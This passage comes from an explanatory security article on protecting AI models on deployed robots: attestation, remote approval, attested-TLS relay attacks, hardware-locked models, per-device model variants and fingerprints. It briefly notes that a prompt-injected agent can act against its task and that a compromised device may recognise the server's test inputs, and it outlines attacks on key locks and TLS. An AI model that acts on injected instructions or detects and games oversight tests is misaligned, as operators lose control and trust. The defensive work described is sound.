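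The same approach applies to authority. The depot's server should enforce the rules, because a thief can alter those stored on a stolen robot but not those on the server. If the server shows each robot only the addresses for its 40 parcels that day, a stolen token exposes 40 addresses instead of the whole customer database. Oesch and colleagues add that no device in the field should be able to sign software releases for the fleet.

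For actions with serious consequences, Microsoft recommends independent approval. On the delivery robot, approval for handing over a valuable parcel at a new address could work like this:

1. The agent proposes the change, and the robot sends the depot its own number, the parcel number and the new address.
2. A person or a separate program at the depot checks the request against information that the robot can't alter, such as a confirmation from the customer's phone.
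3. The depot signs an approval for this one action, valid for ten minutes.
4. The controller of the parcel hatch verifies the signature and unlocks.

The depot's check doesn't help if it relies only on what the robot reports. The hatch controller also needs to be separate from the agent's computer, or an attacker who controls that computer can open the hatch without approval. Even then, a thief can break the hatch open with a crowbar. Remote approval therefore works best for actions that take place away from the device, such as a payment, unlocking a building's front door or a command to other robots.

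A successful attestation doesn't replace this approval. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points out that evidence about an agent's technical state doesn't show whether its authority and permissions match the task. A prompt injection can still manipulate an agent that is running approved software.

If a robot is likely to lose its connection, it can collect approvals for the day's parcels before it leaves the depot. A thief who steals the robot gets any unused approvals, which can do less damage than a general permission to open the hatch anywhere.

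| Measure | What it limits | Cost to a robot that is offline |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys | One extracted key works for one robot | Almost none, but replacing a key may need a visit |
| Release after attestation | Altered software gets no model key | No model after a restart, unless the key is stored locally |
| Short-lived credentials | A stolen token expires | Loses access after the expiry date |
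| Revocation | Servers stop trusting a broken robot | Doesn't learn which other devices to reject |
| Rollback prevention | Old flaws can't return | Keeps current flaws, and can't go back if an update causes trouble |
| Weights kept in a data center | A thief gets only the small model | Loses the larger model's abilities |
| Remote approval | A hijacked agent can't complete serious actions alone | Has to wait, or carry approvals in advance |

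Someone also has to decide what a device may do while nobody can verify it. Oesch and colleagues warn that cutting off a healthy drone or heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack. A delivery robot could finish its current trip and return to the depot, but accept no new parcels. A heart monitor has to keep working, so its maker would have to accept a longer period without verification.

### When the attestation key is stolen

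An attacker who extracts a device's attestation key can sign false statements about its software and hardware, as Chuang and colleagues did with an Intel key. The server can still check which device the key belongs to.

*TEE Anchor*, like Intel's ownership statements for servers, has the owner certify each processor's identifier, so the verifier rejects a key from anyone else's machine. The owner can revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. In tests with Intel TDX, the verifier's check added about 5 milliseconds.

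A robot maker could keep a similar list for each customer's fleet. The list would stop an attacker who bought a robot from a dealer and used its key to request another company's depot credentials. It wouldn't stop an attacker who stole one of that company's own robots until the company noticed the theft and revoked the robot's access. *TEE Anchor* excludes attackers with physical access to the owner's machines from its threat model.

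The server might detect a copied identity if the original robot is still working. It could issue a new random number at every connection and require that number at the next connection. If a thief's laptop connects as robot 417 and receives the new number, the real robot will later present the old one, and the server can block both. An owner who extracts the key can avoid detection by leaving the robot switched off.

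The server can also test a device's behavior by sending inputs with known correct answers and flagging any device that gets them wrong. Oesch and colleagues caution that a compromised device may recognize these tests. Someone who has stolen the model can also run it to get the right answers.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

A robot that consults a larger model in a data center must also check the server. If that model runs in a TEE, the robot can request an attestation before it sends any camera images. SC Media's report on diverted connections conflated two attacks that the underlying research describes separately.

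Both attacks concern attested TLS. TLS is the usual protocol for encrypted internet connections, and the server normally presents a certificate that names it. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examined Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard. In both, the server sends attestation evidence in place of the certificate. The evidence shows what software runs in a TEE, but the client never verifies whose server it is.

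*Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) describes a diversion attack by someone who controls the network and has the attestation key of any one machine in the world. The attacker redirects the robot's connection to that machine and signs the evidence the robot expects. The robot then sends its camera images to the attacker and may act on the answers it receives. Sardar and colleagues conclude that one compromised TEE could break the security of all attested TLS connections.

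In a relay attack, the attacker forwards the robot's request to the legitimate server and presents that server's genuine evidence as their own, so they don't need a stolen attestation key. To prevent this, designers include details of the connection in the evidence, such as a random number from the client or the server's temporary public key. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol, to prove that the seven methods in SC Media's report are insecure against an attacker who obtains the server's temporary private key. That key can leak without physical access, for example through a faulty random-number generator.

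The flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar says in a talk that the security company Trail of Bits had examined Meta's system extensively without finding the relay attack. By September 2026, the software company Privasys had switched to a different method, but Sardar and colleagues still considered the systems of Meta and Edgeless Systems vulnerable.

One recommended method is for the server to attest after the connection is complete. The server first proves its identity with an ordinary certificate. It then signs evidence that contains a new random number from the client and a value derived from the connection's shared secret. Evidence from any other connection contains a different value, so the client rejects it. As of April 2026, Sardar knew of no attack on this method, but a formal proof was still under way.

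*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes another fix, a system that attests that the server's temporary key originated inside the protected virtual machine and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. It needs no changes to existing applications. According to the paper, victims may not notice such an attack because the attacker can read each request and pass it on to the real service, so the answers look normal.

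The ProVerif analysis covers servers that attest to a client. When the delivery robot requests its model key, it is a client attesting to a server, so the results don't automatically apply. The manufacturer should still avoid the same mistake of sending robot 417's credentials to any device that proves it is a genuine robot. Tying the evidence to robot 417 and to the current connection prevents this, but it doesn't stop a thief who has extracted both robot 417's attestation key and its connection key, because the server can't distinguish the thief's computer from the robot.

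### Locking the model to one device

Some defenses assume that an attacker will copy the model, so they try to make the copy less useful. A hardware-locked model gives correct answers only on a device with the right secret key, and weights copied without the key produce nonsense. In a simple version, each bit of the key determines whether the chip reverses the sign of one neuron's result.

Guessing a 256-bit key would take up to 2²⁵⁶ attempts. But if the thief also has a working robot, they can compare its answers with those of the copy. If the comparison reveals whether a single bit is right, the thief can test the bits one at a time and needs at most 512 attempts.

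Researchers have broken a real design, HPNN, without reading its key from the hardware. Oesch and colleagues report that the attack recovered information about the key from the locked model's architecture, its weights, and queries that returned output scores. A device that reveals only its final decision would give such an attacker less information. But a robot's owner may still be able to observe the scores inside it, or extract the key with the physical attacks that work on other keys.

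Locking also leaves the original robot usable, so an attacker who only wants answers from the model, or wants to find images that fool it, can keep querying the robot instead of copying the model.

### Giving each device a different model

An image that fools a stolen copy of the model also fools every robot that runs the same model, even if each robot rearranges its weights. To prevent this, the models have to make different mistakes.

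*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents VeilNN, which turns one trained model into many variants. VeilNN adds groups of neurons whose effects cancel out. For example, two new neurons could compute the same value, which the next layer multiplies by 3 for one neuron and by −3 for the other. VeilNN then slightly changes the weights so that each variant has different boundaries between categories. It also splits, adds and merges layers to make the original model harder to reconstruct.

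In tests of VeilNN on image-recognition models, images crafted using one device's variant fooled the variants on other devices 45.51 percent of the time at one of the stronger settings. Images crafted using the manufacturer's original model fooled them 80.03 percent of the time, so the original must never be on a device. Across the recommended settings, the variants' performance on their normal task differed from the original's by 3.29 percent on average.

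This reduction still leaves a large fleet exposed. If the 45.51 percent rate applied to 1,000 delivery robots passing the same doctored sign, about 455 would misread it. Training a separate model for each device blocked only 30 to 44 percent of attempts, depending on the strength of the attack, compared with 35 to 57 percent for VeilNN.

Oesch and colleagues consider it an open question whether model diversity protects a fleet. Earlier methods trained several different models to vote on one device, and that setup is easier to defend than a fleet where each device relies on a single variant. The benefit probably shrinks as an attacker captures more devices, so Oesch and colleagues want researchers to report results for different numbers of captured devices.

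The manufacturer would also have to test and update every variant, and its verifier would need a separate expected hash for each. A variant might brake too late in rain even if the original did not. Using different models does not protect the robots if they share a key or a firmware flaw.

### Tracing a stolen copy

A watermark is a hidden mark in a model that lets its maker prove ownership. Some methods embed it in the weights, and others train the model to give unusual answers to secret inputs. If all robots have the same watermark, the mark in a stolen copy identifies only the manufacturer. To find out which robot the copy came from, the manufacturer needs to put a different mark, called a fingerprint, in each one.

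The fingerprint has to survive further training, attempts to shrink the model, and attackers who compare copies from several robots to find the differences. A 14-bit fingerprint has 16,384 possible values, enough to give each of 10,000 robots its own. If attackers scramble the bits at random, however, the result has a 61 percent chance of matching a robot in the fleet, most likely one they never broke into. With 64 bits, a random match would be extremely unlikely, but the longer fingerprint must fit into the model without making it worse.

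Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, embedded device-specific marks in language models with up to 15 billion parameters and could read them back completely. They designed the marks for a different purpose, to let the TEE block unauthorized models on a vendor's hardware. The TEE regularly checks a few randomly chosen layers. If an attacker has replaced 4 of 32 layers and each check covers 4, one check misses the change 57 percent of the time, but ten checks all miss it only 0.4 percent of the time. The design assumes that the TEE is intact and the operating system is trustworthy, so the checks offer little assurance on a robot whose owner has broken into either.

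Fingerprints work best against customers who have signed a contract and have something to lose. If a copy appears for sale, the manufacturer can identify the robot it came from and sue the customer. A competitor who runs the copy privately may never be discovered. If the copy came from a stolen robot, the fingerprint identifies the customer who was robbed, not the thief.
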